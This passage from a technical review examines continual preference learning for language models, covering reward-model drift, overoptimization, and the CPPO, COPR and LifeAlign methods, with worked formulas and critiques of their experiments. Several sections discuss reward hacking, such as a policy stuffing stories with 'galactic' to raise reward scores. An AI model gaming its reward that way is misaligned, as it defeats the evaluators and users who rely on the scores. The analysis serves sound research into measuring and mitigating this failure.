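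Even with a fixed labeler, repeated retraining may not converge, because each reward model shapes the policy that generates the answers used to train the next reward model. Researchers studying performative prediction, where a model's predictions change its future data, call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. One theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Wolf and colleagues note that RLHF generally violates the last condition, because a small change in reward can produce a very different policy. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex either. The plateau after three rounds therefore doesn't prove that the process has converged.

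### Overoptimization in larger models

Overoptimization also occurs in larger models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for clinical counseling and for creative writing, using a fixed reward model for each task. The reward scores kept rising, but performance on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

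The researchers then retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had discovered, but this did not prevent reward hacking, their term for overoptimization. Their method, Dynalize, did better by correcting the reward during policy training. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and describes at most one new habit. A second model subtracts half a point from an answer's reward for each listed habit the answer shows.

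With the original reward models, this gave final scores of 3.80 in counseling and 60.5 in writing. The method needs no new human comparisons, but it relies on a language model to determine what counts as a bad habit.

### Updating without starting over

Few experiments test incremental updates to language reward models. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists continual learning as a direction for future work. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 each lack either a direct test of forgetting or a comparison with a model trained on all the data.

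Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied generative judges, language models that read a question and two answers, write a verdict, and can serve as reward models. They trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on pairs of answers to difficult math problems. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, so the right verdict never changed.

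Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Training from scratch on the newer answers raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points. Continuing to train the old judge on the newer answers did nearly as well for two of the three models. On the older answers, the continually trained judge did better than the judge trained only on newer answers in two cases and worse in the third.

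Forgetting may have been mild because judging the two sets of answers required similar skills. Judges trained only on the newer answers were almost as good on the older answers as judges trained on the older ones. Singh and colleagues did not train a judge on both sets together, so their results don't show whether sequential training is worse than pooling the data.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. They compared this with collecting all the comparisons before any training, and with retraining from scratch on all the data so far after every 25,600 comparisons. A larger reward model simulated the human choices. With the same number of comparisons, both incremental updating and periodic retraining did much better than training once. According to the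 paper, more frequent retraining also works better but eventually takes too much compute, which incremental updates avoid.

In earlier incremental methods, the policy improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal for the policy. They did not test whether the reward model became less accurate on earlier comparisons. Forgetting was also less likely in their setup than in the Reddit experiment, because the prompts came in random order and every batch had a similar mix of topics.

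*HPSv3++* (2026) updated a reward model that scores generated images and tested it on its old data. It used orthogonal gradient descent, which at each step calculates one parameter update from new comparisons and another from stored old ones. If the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the new update. For example, if the update to two parameters is (3, −1) from the new data and (0, 2) from the old data, the method changes the parameters by (3, 0).

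Accuracy on the old test set fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%. On new test sets it rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for visual quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for how well images matched their prompts. There is no plain fine-tuning result for comparison, so it is unclear how much forgetting the method prevented. The method could also block a legitimate change of preference. If people reverse a judgment, the new update may point exactly opposite to the old one, and the method would then remove all of the new update. In robotics, *FLoRA* (2025) tries to limit forgetting by adapting a reward model to new preferences with only low-rank updates, which restrict how the parameters can change.

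A reward model can also train on the policy's answers without new human labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAVE, which estimates the average score for each prompt, treats answers clearly above it as good and those clearly below it as bad, and trains the reward model to separate the two groups further. Across six benchmarks, average accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter reward model rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Replacing the learned estimate with the simple average of the current answers' scores cut accuracy to about 69%, so these updates can make the reward model much less accurate if the estimate is poor.

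The same study continued training the original reward model on the UltraFeedback comparisons. Average accuracy rose to 76.4%, and scores did not fall on any of the six benchmarks. This is more encouraging than the Reddit result, but the benchmarks test forgetting only indirectly because they were not held-out samples of the model's original training data.

*Cooper* (2025) also updates the reward model during policy training, but on reasoning tasks, where fixed rules can check some answers and provide an outside signal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating a policy and its evaluator together may just lead to reward hacking that is harder to detect. SAVE has no outside signal, because its labels come from the reward model's own scores. If people grew tired of six-step answers, a reward model that still scored those answers highly would keep labeling them as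 good.

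## CPPO: weighting each sample for learning or for retention

A policy can lose earlier behavior even if its reward model retains the earlier preferences. Zhang and colleagues, whose side test measured forgetting in reward models, designed Continual Proximal Policy Optimization (CPPO) to limit this loss without storing old data. CPPO modifies the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO by giving each sampled answer one weight for learning the new reward and another for staying close to the old policy.

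### PPO's clipped objective

PPO trains on batches of answers that the current policy has written and the reward model has scored. A value function estimates the expected score, and an answer's advantage is roughly how far its score falls above or below that estimate. PPO takes several training steps on the same batch, raising the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowering the probability of the rest.

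Reusing a batch saves work, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that repeated steps without a limit often change the policy destructively. Their remedy uses ρ, a token's probability under the policy now divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. For each token, PPO maximizes

L_clip = min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

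The clip function replaces any ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2 and an advantage of +1, raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 lifts the objective from 1 to 1.2, and raising it further does not increase the objective. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token with an advantage of −1 whose ratio has risen to 1.5 gives an objective of −1.5, and training still lowers its probability.

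On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average score of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. The clip does little to preserve what a model learned from an earlier preference dataset, because it limits change only relative to the policy at the start of the current batch. For example, ten batches that each raise a token's probability by 20% multiply it by about six.

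### The retention penalty

Limiting total drift requires comparing the current policy with the one saved after the previous dataset. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes similar comparisons by applying a KL penalty between neighbors in a chain of policies that change at different speeds. CPPO starts from the same idea, but a full KL term requires the old policy's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

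A CPPO batch has 512 summaries of up to 50 tokens, and the vocabulary has nearly 50,000 entries. Storing all those probabilities takes 1.28 billion numbers, or 2.56 gigabytes at two bytes each. (The paper's figure of 1.28 gigabytes allows only one byte.) CPPO stores just the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, which takes 25,600 numbers, or about 51 kilobytes. The penalty for each token is

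L_keep = ( log π_new(token) − log π_old(token) )²

If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the penalty is 0.05. If it falls to 0.1, the penalty is 2.6.

Using this penalty in place of KL divergence has a sound basis. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that half the squared difference is a biased estimate of KL divergence, but that its average gradient equals the KL gradient when the samples come from the current policy. *Advantage Matching* (2026) also treats the two as equivalent for optimization. The equivalence is only approximate in CPPO, which takes several steps on each batch and weights the samples unequally. Tang and Munos also point out that token-by-token penalties ignore how one token changes the choices that follow.

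A bigger gap between theory and practice is which prompts the penalty applies to. The theoretical objective applies it to old prompts, but the old data is assumed to be unavailable in the experiments, so the published algorithm applies it to answers to new prompts. Any protection for the old topics therefore has to come through parameters that the old and new topics share.

### Five kinds of sample

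For a sampled answer x, the full objective is

average of [ α(x) × L_clip − β(x) × L_keep − c × L_value ]

L_value is the value function's squared error, and c is a constant. β(x) is a weight for one answer, unlike the fixed β that scaled the KL penalty in earlier formulas. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives ordinary PPO.

CPPO's weights are meant to concentrate learning on answers that the policy is likely to give, since users will see those, and to limit retention to the old policy's good answers. To set the weights, CPPO compares each answer's probability and reward with the batch averages. A value counts as high or low if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations above or below the average.

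| Type | Probability | Reward | Learning weight α | Retention weight β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | High | High | Rises | Rises |
| Overfitting | High | Low | Rises | Falls |
| High-variance | Low | High | Rises | Falls |
| Noisy | Low | Low | Falls | Falls |
| Normal | Either value is near average | Either value is near average | 1 | 1 |

An overfitting answer is a poor one that the policy gives often. PPO has to make it rarer, and a strong retention penalty would hinder that. A high-variance answer is a good one that the policy seldom gives, and the penalty would keep it rare. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy answers lead to overoptimization, so CPPO lowers both the learning and retention weights for them. If probability and reward followed independent bell curves, about 84% of answers would be normal, and the special weights would affect only the other 16%.

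The simpler version of CPPO calculates the weights from a fixed formula. Take a summary with a probability 1.36 standard deviations above the batch average and a reward 1.19 below it. It is an overfitting sample, so

α = 1.36 / 0.85 = 1.6

β = 2 − 1.19 / 0.85 = 0.6

The update that makes this summary less likely gets 1.6 times its usual weight, and the penalty for departing from the old policy gets 0.6 times its usual weight. If the reward were instead 1.19 standard deviations above average, the summary would be a high-performance sample with an α of 1.6 and a β of 1.4. The formula keeps every weight between 0.5 and 2.5.

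The weighting also changes abruptly at a threshold. If the same summary's reward is 0.84 standard deviations below average, it counts as normal and α is 1, but at 0.86 below, α is 1.6. For high-variance samples, the formula printed in the paper has the wrong signs, so it would lower α and raise β, contrary to the paper's own rule.

A second version learns the weights. For each batch of 512 answers, it fits 1,024 parameters, one α and one β per answer, and discards them before the next batch. The loss used for fitting keeps the weights near 1 while pushing those of each answer type in the direction shown in the table. Fitting takes about 8 seconds per batch, compared with 400 seconds for generating the answers with the smallest model. The loss depends on an answer's type but not on its distance from the thresholds, so the learned weights may be less finely graded than the formula's.

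### Two rounds of Reddit summaries

The main experiment used the same split of Reddit posts as the reward-model test, with relationship posts first and other topics second. The policy was GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. It was trained with supervised learning on summaries of relationship posts, then with reinforcement learning on each set of posts in turn. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on both sets scored the results.

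The paper's "score forgetting ratio" is a difference rather than a ratio. It equals the judge's average score on relationship posts after the first round minus its average score on the same posts after the second. Positive values mean forgetting.

| Method | Relationship posts, after round 1 | Other posts, after round 2 | Forgetting | All posts, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential PPO, unprotected reward model | 2.63 | 2.55 | 0.144 | 2.50 |
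| Sequential PPO, protected reward model | 2.63 | 2.69 | 0.080 | 2.61 |
| Retraining on all data with PPO | 2.63 | 2.73 | 0.061 | 2.67 |
| PPO with elastic weight consolidation | 2.83 | 2.82 | 0.040 | 2.80 |
| CPPO, fixed formula | 3.02 | 2.98 | −0.164 | 3.10 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.18 | 3.09 | −0.161 | 3.21 |
| Human-written summaries | 2.96 | 2.81 | – | 2.90 |

CPPO performed much better than both sequential PPO and retraining on all the data, and its summaries of relationship posts improved during the second round. The fairest sequential baseline is PPO in the second row, because both it and CPPO used a reward model protected by memory-aware synapses. That protection alone removed almost half of PPO's forgetting, so part of the forgetting that seems to come from the policy comes from the reward model.

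In one example, a woman complains that her boyfriend would rather see his friends than her. After the second round, the summary from PPO without protection against forgetting wrongly said that the boyfriend had a boyfriend. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to forgetting, since the word "boyfriend" is common in relationship posts and almost absent from the others. CPPO's summary was accurate. The judge scored PPO's summary at 1.44 and CPPO's at 1.82, a smaller gap than many of those between methods in the table. This is only one example, but it makes it hard to infer summary quality from the average scores.

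### Removing parts of the method

Each ablation switches off one part of the method. The paper does not specify whether these variants use the fixed formula or learned weights, so the table includes both full versions.

| Variant | Relationship posts, after round 1 | Other posts, after round 2 | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CPPO, fixed formula | 3.02 | 2.98 | −0.164 |
| Full CPPO, learned weights | 3.18 | 3.09 | −0.161 |
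| Every α set to 1 | 2.84 | 2.75 | −0.031 |
| Every β set to 1 | 2.48 | 2.52 | 0.051 |
| Every β set to 0 | 2.01 | 2.44 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary PPO (α = 1, β = 0) | 2.63 | 2.69 | 0.080 |

Without a retention penalty, the learning weights lowered the first-round score from PPO's 2.63 to 2.01, and training became unstable. Adding a uniform penalty recovered only part of the drop. The retention weights helped even without the learning weights, but using both gave the largest gains.

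These scores don't include a variant with a uniform penalty and no sample weighting, where α and β are both 1. The paper plots part of this variant's training and describes it as more stable than PPO but slow to learn. Its final scores would have shown how much the five-way classification adds beyond keeping the policy near the old one.

The paper calls CPPO insensitive to its settings, which is true of the forgetting figures but less so of the scores. Raising the learning rate for the learned weights from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the second-round score from 3.09 to 2.82, a drop equal to two-thirds of CPPO's lead over PPO with the same protected reward model.

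### Better retention or better training?

CPPO was already ahead after the first round, 3.18 to 2.63, when there was no earlier preference dataset to forget and its penalty only kept the policy near the supervised model. By the end of the second round, its lead on relationship posts had grown from 0.55 to 0.79, so about 70% of the final lead existed before training on the second dataset began.

Ordinary PPO was also a weak baseline. All eight other modified methods in the comparison beat it in the first round, with scores from 2.69 to 2.87. In the second round, PPO's training became unstable after about 7,000 of 25,600 steps. Zhang and colleagues cite this instability to explain why CPPO beat retraining on all the data. CPPO also did better than PPO at finding short paths, writing positive film reviews and summarizing news, three tasks that each had a single dataset and nothing to retain.

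PPO performed much better in earlier work on the same Reddit data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' human evaluation, a PPO model of about that size scored clearly below human-written summaries. The two studies used different pretrained models and raters, but the contrast suggests that a better-tuned PPO would have narrowed CPPO's lead.

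PPO is easy to get slightly wrong. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 details that matter when reproducing the Reddit work. Two of its 1-billion-parameter runs reached higher rewards, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

The retrained policy used ordinary PPO, so the comparison between CPPO (3.21) and retraining (2.67) varies both the algorithm and whether the model trains on the datasets in sequence or combined. Running CPPO on the combined data would separate the two effects. Without that test, the result is weak evidence that a developer who can keep the old data should stop retraining on it.

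The improvement on old posts also needs a control. Summarizing a post about travel is much like summarizing one about a breakup, and the second round trained the policy for another 25,600 steps. Continuing CPPO on relationship posts for the same number of steps might have raised the score just as much.

### What human readers found

The judge is a reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models that guided the policies, so it may make the same errors. It scored CPPO's summaries above human-written ones, 3.21 to 2.90. On ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, CPPO with learned weights scored 0.179 at the end, compared with 0.200 for retraining and 0.237 for supervised training alone. Stiennon and colleagues consider ROUGE a rough proxy for quality, so CPPO's lower score is at most weak evidence that its summaries are worse.

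Human ratings are better evidence. People rated summaries of 100 posts, written by humans, ChatGPT and two GPT-2 XL models, one trained with CPPO and the other with PPO. Human-written summaries averaged 4.90, ChatGPT's 4.76, CPPO's 4.73 and PPO's 4.37. The gap between CPPO and PPO had a p-value of 0.037, so a gap that large would be fairly unlikely by chance alone. Unlike the model judge, people rated the human-written summaries highest, although they were rating a larger CPPO model than the judge did. The paper gives no human ratings from before and after the second round, so this evaluation supports CPPO's summary quality but doesn't test its retention.

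CPPO also does not prevent overoptimization. When training ran for 100,000 steps, the reward model's scores kept rising but the judge's scores did not keep pace, and Zhang and colleagues recommend stopping early.

### A larger model and three groups of topics

A second experiment, in the paper's appendix, is a harder test of retention. It used Llama-7B and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which covers 18 Reddit forums. The researchers divided the forums into three groups chosen so that reward models trained on one group did poorly on the others. The last group included legal advice, baking and veterinary questions. A separate reward model from Stanford scored the answers from 0 to 1.

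CPPO's advantage nearly disappeared. With learned weights, its final average was 0.890, against 0.879 for retraining on all the data and 0.874 for PPO, each with a reported spread of about 0.04. Backward transfer was −0.013 for CPPO and −0.017 for PPO, a difference far smaller than the spread of about 0.03. Retraining caused almost no forgetting, at −0.0004. The paper reports that training was much more stable with Llama-7B than with GPT-2, which fits the view that CPPO's large gains on the small model came mainly from stabilizing PPO.

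### When the preferences themselves change

The paper opens with the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when government policy and public opinion changed from stage to stage, but its experiments change only the topic. *LifeAlign* (2025), which proposes a rival method, objects that so few tasks can't represent real shifts in values.

CPPO's weights might handle a reversed preference better than a uniform penalty would. Suppose people have tired of six-step answers about stains and the updated reward model has learned this. On new prompts, a six-step answer would have a high probability and a low reward. CPPO would classify it as overfitting and give more weight to making it less likely and less weight to staying close to the old policy.

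The same thing would happen if the reward model had forgotten the preference for the steps. CPPO assumes that the update leaves scores on old prompts almost unchanged, but the reward-model test showed that this is only roughly true. The weights depend on the current reward and the current probability, so they are the same whether people have dropped a preference or the reward model has forgotten it.

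## COPR and LifeAlign: continual preference learning without reinforcement learning

CPPO needs a reward model and reinforcement learning, but no old data. Several members of the CPPO team later developed Continual Optimal Policy Regularization (COPR), which uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning but stores a small share of the old ranked answers. It trains the policy directly on ranked answers, as DPO does. LifeAlign, from a group at East China Normal University, also stores old comparisons, and it filters the change in the model's parameters after each round.

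COPR has two main versions. The formulas and most of the figures below come from the 2024 preprint. The version in the Findings of ACL 2025 changed the reward and the loss but reported similar results.

### A fixed target for each ranked list

DPO keeps widening the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one as long as training continues. COPR instead calculates in advance how likely each answer should be. The optimal-policy formula gives those probabilities, but it requires the partition function, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can compute for a language model.

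COPR avoids it by looking only at the answers that people ranked. For a ranked list Y, the target share of answer y is

P*(y) = π_prev(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Σ π_prev(y′) exp(r(y′)/β)

where the sum covers only the answers in Y. The paper calls this the sampling distribution. The partition function would divide every term above and below the line, so it cancels, and so does any offset that applies to all of a prompt's rewards.

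The reward comes from the ranking alone. With J answers ranked from worst (j = 1) to best (j = J), the preprint sets

r = (2j − J − 1) / J

This formula approximates a Bradley-Terry reward model early in training, when all the model's scores are still near zero. Each comparison then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by about the same amount. The answer at rank j wins j − 1 comparisons and loses J − j, so its score is proportional to 2j − J − 1.

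Suppose a labeler ranks three answers to the wine-stain prompt: the six steps, then the single sentence, then a suggestion to use bleach. With invented starting shares and β at 1, the targets are:

| Answer | Share under previous policy | Reward | Share × exp(reward) | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps | 0.20 | +0.67 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| One sentence | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Bleach | 0.50 | −0.67 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

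The target order now matches the labeler's, but the bleach answer keeps a 27% share. A smaller β moves the policy further. At β = 0.5 the six-step answer's target is 64%, and at 0.1, a common value for DPO, it is 99.8%. The targets are therefore moderate only if the developer chooses β carefully. They also don't reflect how strongly the labeler felt, since every list of three gets the same rewards whether the worst answer is slightly dull or dangerous.

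The preprint trains the policy by minimizing the KL divergence between its shares and the target shares. KL weights each answer by the policy's current share, so a good answer that the policy almost never gives has little influence. If the six-step answer had a 1% share and a 41% target, its term in the KL sum would be −0.04. The published version instead uses the squared difference between the logarithms of the two shares, which is 13.8 for the same answer. The published version also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a random number between 0 and 1.

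Matching the shares does not constrain the answers' total probability. A policy could have exactly the right shares while making all three answers a thousand times less likely than before. To prevent this, COPR adds ordinary supervised training on the top-ranked answer, although removing this training lowered the average score only from 0.774 to 0.773.

### Constraints from old prompts

COPR keeps a sample of old prompts, their ranked answers and the targets it calculated for them. When training on a new dataset begins, it measures how far the policy is from those targets and requires that the distance not grow. The targets are only a few numbers per prompt, but the developer needs permission to keep the prompts and answers.

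With one old dataset, the training loss is

loss = (new loss + λ × excess) / (1 + λ)

The excess is the current distance from the old targets minus the distance at the start. The multiplier λ sets the constraint's weight, and after each step its logarithm changes by α × λ × excess, where α is a learning rate. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, an excess of 0.5 raises λ to 1.05, and an excess of −0.5 lowers it to 0.95. When λ is 3, the new data has a quarter of the total weight.

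COPR's target for an old example stays fixed however often the example is replayed, whereas each replay of a DPO pair further widens the gap between its two responses. In the published experiments, the gap on stored examples grew significantly under DPO with replay, and the model's answers became repetitive. On a measure of distinct two-word phrases, DPO scored 0.42, COPR 0.66 and human-written text 0.69.

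### Dialogue, summaries and film reviews

COPR trained Llama-7B on three datasets in turn: 35,200 examples of helpful and harmless dialogue, 14,800 of Reddit summaries and 24,900 of film reviews. In the review task, the policy has to finish a partial review in a positive tone. Each task has a separate model that scores outputs from 0 to 1. The scoring model for reviews is a small sentiment classifier, so "preference" in that task means only that the text sounds positive.

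COPR and DPO both used 5% replay. The version with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) had no replay and learned only from the best answers. The first column of scores below comes from adding each method's reported loss back to its final scores.

| Method | Dialogue and summaries, when learned | Dialogue and summaries, at the end | All three tasks, at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPR | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.774 | 0.029 |
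| DPO with replay | 0.826 | 0.802 | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| Supervised training with EWC | 0.795 | 0.782 | 0.736 | 0.013 |

COPR forgot more than twice as much as EWC but still ended with better results on the old tasks, because it had learned them better initially. Ranking these three methods by forgetting alone would put them in the wrong order. In the published version, COPR's average is 0.778 and its forgetting is 0.019.

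Retraining with RLHF on all the data averaged 0.786 across the three tasks, slightly higher than COPR. Its scores varied by 0.04 to 0.07 on each task, much more than its lead over COPR.

Removing the constraints cut COPR's average to 0.700. That variant uses no old data, so a more useful test is to replace the constraints with plain replay of the old targets. This gave 0.755, about the same as DPO with replay, which suggests that the fixed targets alone did not put COPR ahead. With constraints but λ fixed at 1, the average was 0.761. The starting distance is constant and does not affect the gradient, so this variant is also a kind of replay. Most of COPR's lead over DPO therefore seems to depend on letting λ change during training.

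GPT-4 and human raters also favored COPR over DPO, but the human raters started from GPT-4's scores and modified them, so their ratings aren't independent evidence. GPT-4 graded generously. When asked whether to do anything about slugs in the garden, the DPO policy replied only that they were pretty, and GPT-4 gave that reply 3.5 out of 5. COPR's reply suggested mulch and a beer trap, and got 4.5.

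### How much to store, and in what order

The preprint also varied the share of old data in replay.

| Share of old data stored | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.054 |
| 1% | 0.764 | 0.041 |
| 2% | 0.778 | 0.022 |
| 5% | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| 10% | 0.784 | 0.019 |

Storing 1% of the first two datasets, about 500 examples, brought most of the improvement in the average score. The paper concludes that COPR is not very sensitive to replay size, which is fair for the average score, but forgetting fell by more than half as replay increased from 1% to 10%. Results were better at 2% than at 5%, probably because of noise, as each setting had only three random seeds.

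Across four of the six possible task orders, the average ranged from 0.762 to 0.784 and forgetting from 0.027 to 0.049. Forgetting was highest when the order was summaries, dialogue, reviews. An exact optimizer would reach the same policy in any order, but real training stops early. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that sequential and pooled training are then different procedures.

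These results are encouraging for a developer who can keep only a little old data. But a few hundred examples may be enough here because the preferences for film reviews don't contradict those for Reddit summaries.

### LifeAlign's focal loss

*LifeAlign*, which appeared at AAAI 2026, also tries to stop replay from pushing on pairs that the model already gets right. Let m be the DPO margin for a pair, meaning the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. DPO's loss is −log σ(m). LifeAlign uses

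loss = −(1 − σ(m))² log σ(m)

The extra factor shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the preferred answer. A loss of this shape is called a focal loss. The factor's effect is clearest in the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training changes the margin.

| Margin | Push under DPO | Push under LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (model favors the wrong answer) | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| 0 (no preference learned) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
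| 3 (model favors the right answer) | 0.047 | 0.0003 |

A pair that the model has learned well gets less than 1% of the gradient it would get under DPO. A new pair starts at a margin of zero if the policy still matches the reference model. At that margin, the factor is 0.25 and the gradient is 60% of DPO's. The paper instead describes the factor as close to 1 for new pairs, which would make the two losses nearly identical for them.

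LifeAlign measures the margin against the model as it was before alignment, so a pair from an earlier round keeps the margin it has gained. If a developer reset the reference model every round, all margins would return to zero and the loss could no longer distinguish old pairs from new ones.

### Filtering the parameter update

LifeAlign trains with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small matrices to add to them. After training on each dataset, LifeAlign edits these matrices in two steps before making the change permanent.

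The first step removes small components. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate directions of change, each with a size called its singular value. LifeAlign keeps just enough of the largest directions to account for 90% of the total squared size. If the singular values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, their squares add up to 35.25. The first accounts for 71% and the first two for 96%, so LifeAlign keeps two and drops the rest as noise. A preference that affects only a few prompts might also produce a small component, which this step would remove.

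The second step shrinks the part of the update that lies in the same directions as earlier updates. Suppose the earlier updates all point along the first axis and the new update is (4, 3). LifeAlign halves the overlapping part, (4, 0), and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (2, 3).

The paper treats the overlapping part of an update as conflicting with earlier learning, but overlap can also reinforce that learning. LifeAlign would reduce an update of (−4, 3), which partly undoes the earlier change, to (−2, 3). It would also reduce an update of (4, 3), which reinforces the earlier change, to (2, 3).

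Halving the overlap gave the best results among the factors tested, which ranged from 0 (remove it) to 1 (leave it unchanged). The paper attributes this to high values constraining new learning too much, but under its formula a value of 1 applies no constraint.

### Six datasets in sequence

The LifeAlign experiments trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in this order: general instructions, questions with human-written answers, harmless dialogue, helpful dialogue, a second safety dataset and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On each dataset, the model went through supervised training and then DPO.

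Each score is the average of BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and a grade from a DeepSeek language model. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure word overlap with a reference answer, which the DeepSeek model is also given when it grades a response.

| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all six datasets | 38.0 | – |
| LifeAlign | 37.7 | +0.9 |
| A separate model for each dataset | 36.9 | – |
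| Simple replay | 32.2 | −4.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 26.1 | −8.8 |
| CPPO, re-implemented | 25.9 | −8.4 |
| Sequential training, no protection | 22.3 | −13.4 |

LifeAlign almost matched joint training and may have slightly exceeded it, though the difference is too small to matter either way. The paper reports a BLEU-4 score of 30.6 for joint training, but joint training's scores on the six datasets average 29.0. Using 29.0 lowers its overall result to 37.5.

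Filtering the update raised the final average more than the focal loss did. The average was 31.6 with neither, 34.5 with the focal loss alone, 36.2 with filtering alone, and 37.7 with both.

LifeAlign's lead over simple replay depends heavily on the model. It was 5.5 points on Qwen, but only 1.4 on Mistral-7B and 1.8 on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Replay also did better on Qwen when the datasets came in reverse order, with a backward transfer of −3.4 on the DeepSeek grades, compared with −6.7 in the original order. LifeAlign's backward transfer was slightly positive in both orders. Simple replay is easier to build, and a developer using Mistral or LLaMA would lose little by choosing it.

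### Does CPPO forget?

In the CPPO paper's main experiment, scores on old Reddit posts rose during the second round, but LifeAlign's version of CPPO lost 8.4 points on average. The experiments differ in so many ways that both results could be right.

One difference is that CPPO's main test changed only the topic of the summaries, while LifeAlign's went from general instructions through safety dialogue to factual questions. The published version of *COPR* is a useful check because it shares several authors with CPPO, and it also found that CPPO forgets more when the task changes than when only the topic does. On dialogue, summaries and reviews, CPPO's backward transfer (−0.031) and average (0.742) were both worse than those of DPO with replay. On the three groups of Reddit forums, CPPO came first with 0.890, ahead of COPR's 0.877. *COPR* attributes the difference to CPPO's reward model, which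 memory-aware synapses protects less well when the tasks are very different.

CPPO was also at a disadvantage to replay and LifeAlign because it stores no old examples. Elastic weight consolidation, which doesn't store them either, is a fairer comparison, and its scores were almost the same as CPPO's. Both methods led to much less forgetting than training with no protection against it.

It is harder to judge how closely LifeAlign's version of CPPO follows the original. CPPO uses a reward model's score for each sampled answer to set its weights, but LifeAlign describes a common procedure of supervised training followed by DPO, which has no such scores. LifeAlign also describes CPPO's two weights as parameters for clipping and reward scaling, whereas the original uses them for learning and retention. The default settings it reports differ from those of CPPO's main Reddit experiment, with a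 threshold multiplier of 1.0 instead of 0.85 and a maximum weight of 2.0 instead of 2.5. If probability and reward followed independent bell curves, the higher threshold would cut the share of answers with special weights from 16% to 10%.

The supervised stage may cause some of the forgetting by itself. LifeAlign repeats it for every dataset, at a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO stage. The original CPPO experiment used supervised training only once, before the first round.

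BLEU-4 scores an answer by the runs of up to four words it shares with a reference answer. If the reference says to blot the stain and soak the shirt in cold water with dish soap, an answer that says to dab it with a towel and leave it in cool suds scores close to zero, even though the advice is the same. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words in common, has a similar weakness, and neither metric measures which answer people prefer.

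In LifeAlign's results on the questions with human-written answers, CPPO's final BLEU-4 score was 0.5, compared with 22.8 for a model trained on that dataset alone, but the DeepSeek grades were much closer, at 38.5 and 53.1. The last dataset, TruthfulQA, has short reference answers, and BLEU penalizes answers that are shorter than the reference, so the policy may have learned to be brief rather than forgotten how to answer. *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving* (2026), a study of DPO applied over a chain of related training campaigns, cites earlier evidence that apparent forgetting in language models can come from this kind of drift instead of lost knowledge.

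On Mistral-7B, CPPO's backward transfer was −9.9 by BLEU-4, which indicates forgetting, but +0.04 by the DeepSeek grades, which does not. Its final grade was 47, well below replay's 59, so it mainly kept scores that were low to begin with.

LifeAlign's experiment provides reasonable evidence that CPPO's approach offers limited protection against forgetting across very different tasks, but little evidence about whether the original algorithm forgets on similar ones. Running the original CPPO code on LifeAlign's datasets, with people or a reward model comparing the answers, would help settle the question.

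### Newer methods and reversed preferences

LifeAlign's baselines don't include COPR, so there is no direct comparison between the two. Chen and colleagues call continual alignment the most under-studied stage of continual learning for language models, and describe COPR's benchmarks as small and not yet widely adopted. They also list LifeAlign as a PPO method, but it uses a modified DPO loss.

Some newer work uses preference learning to prevent forgetting in general. *φ-DPO* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text, builds pairs in which the preferred output shows that the model remembers old tasks and the rejected output shows forgetting. It uses the previous round's model as the reference. The labels reflect what the model should remember, so the method doesn't test adaptation to changing human preferences.

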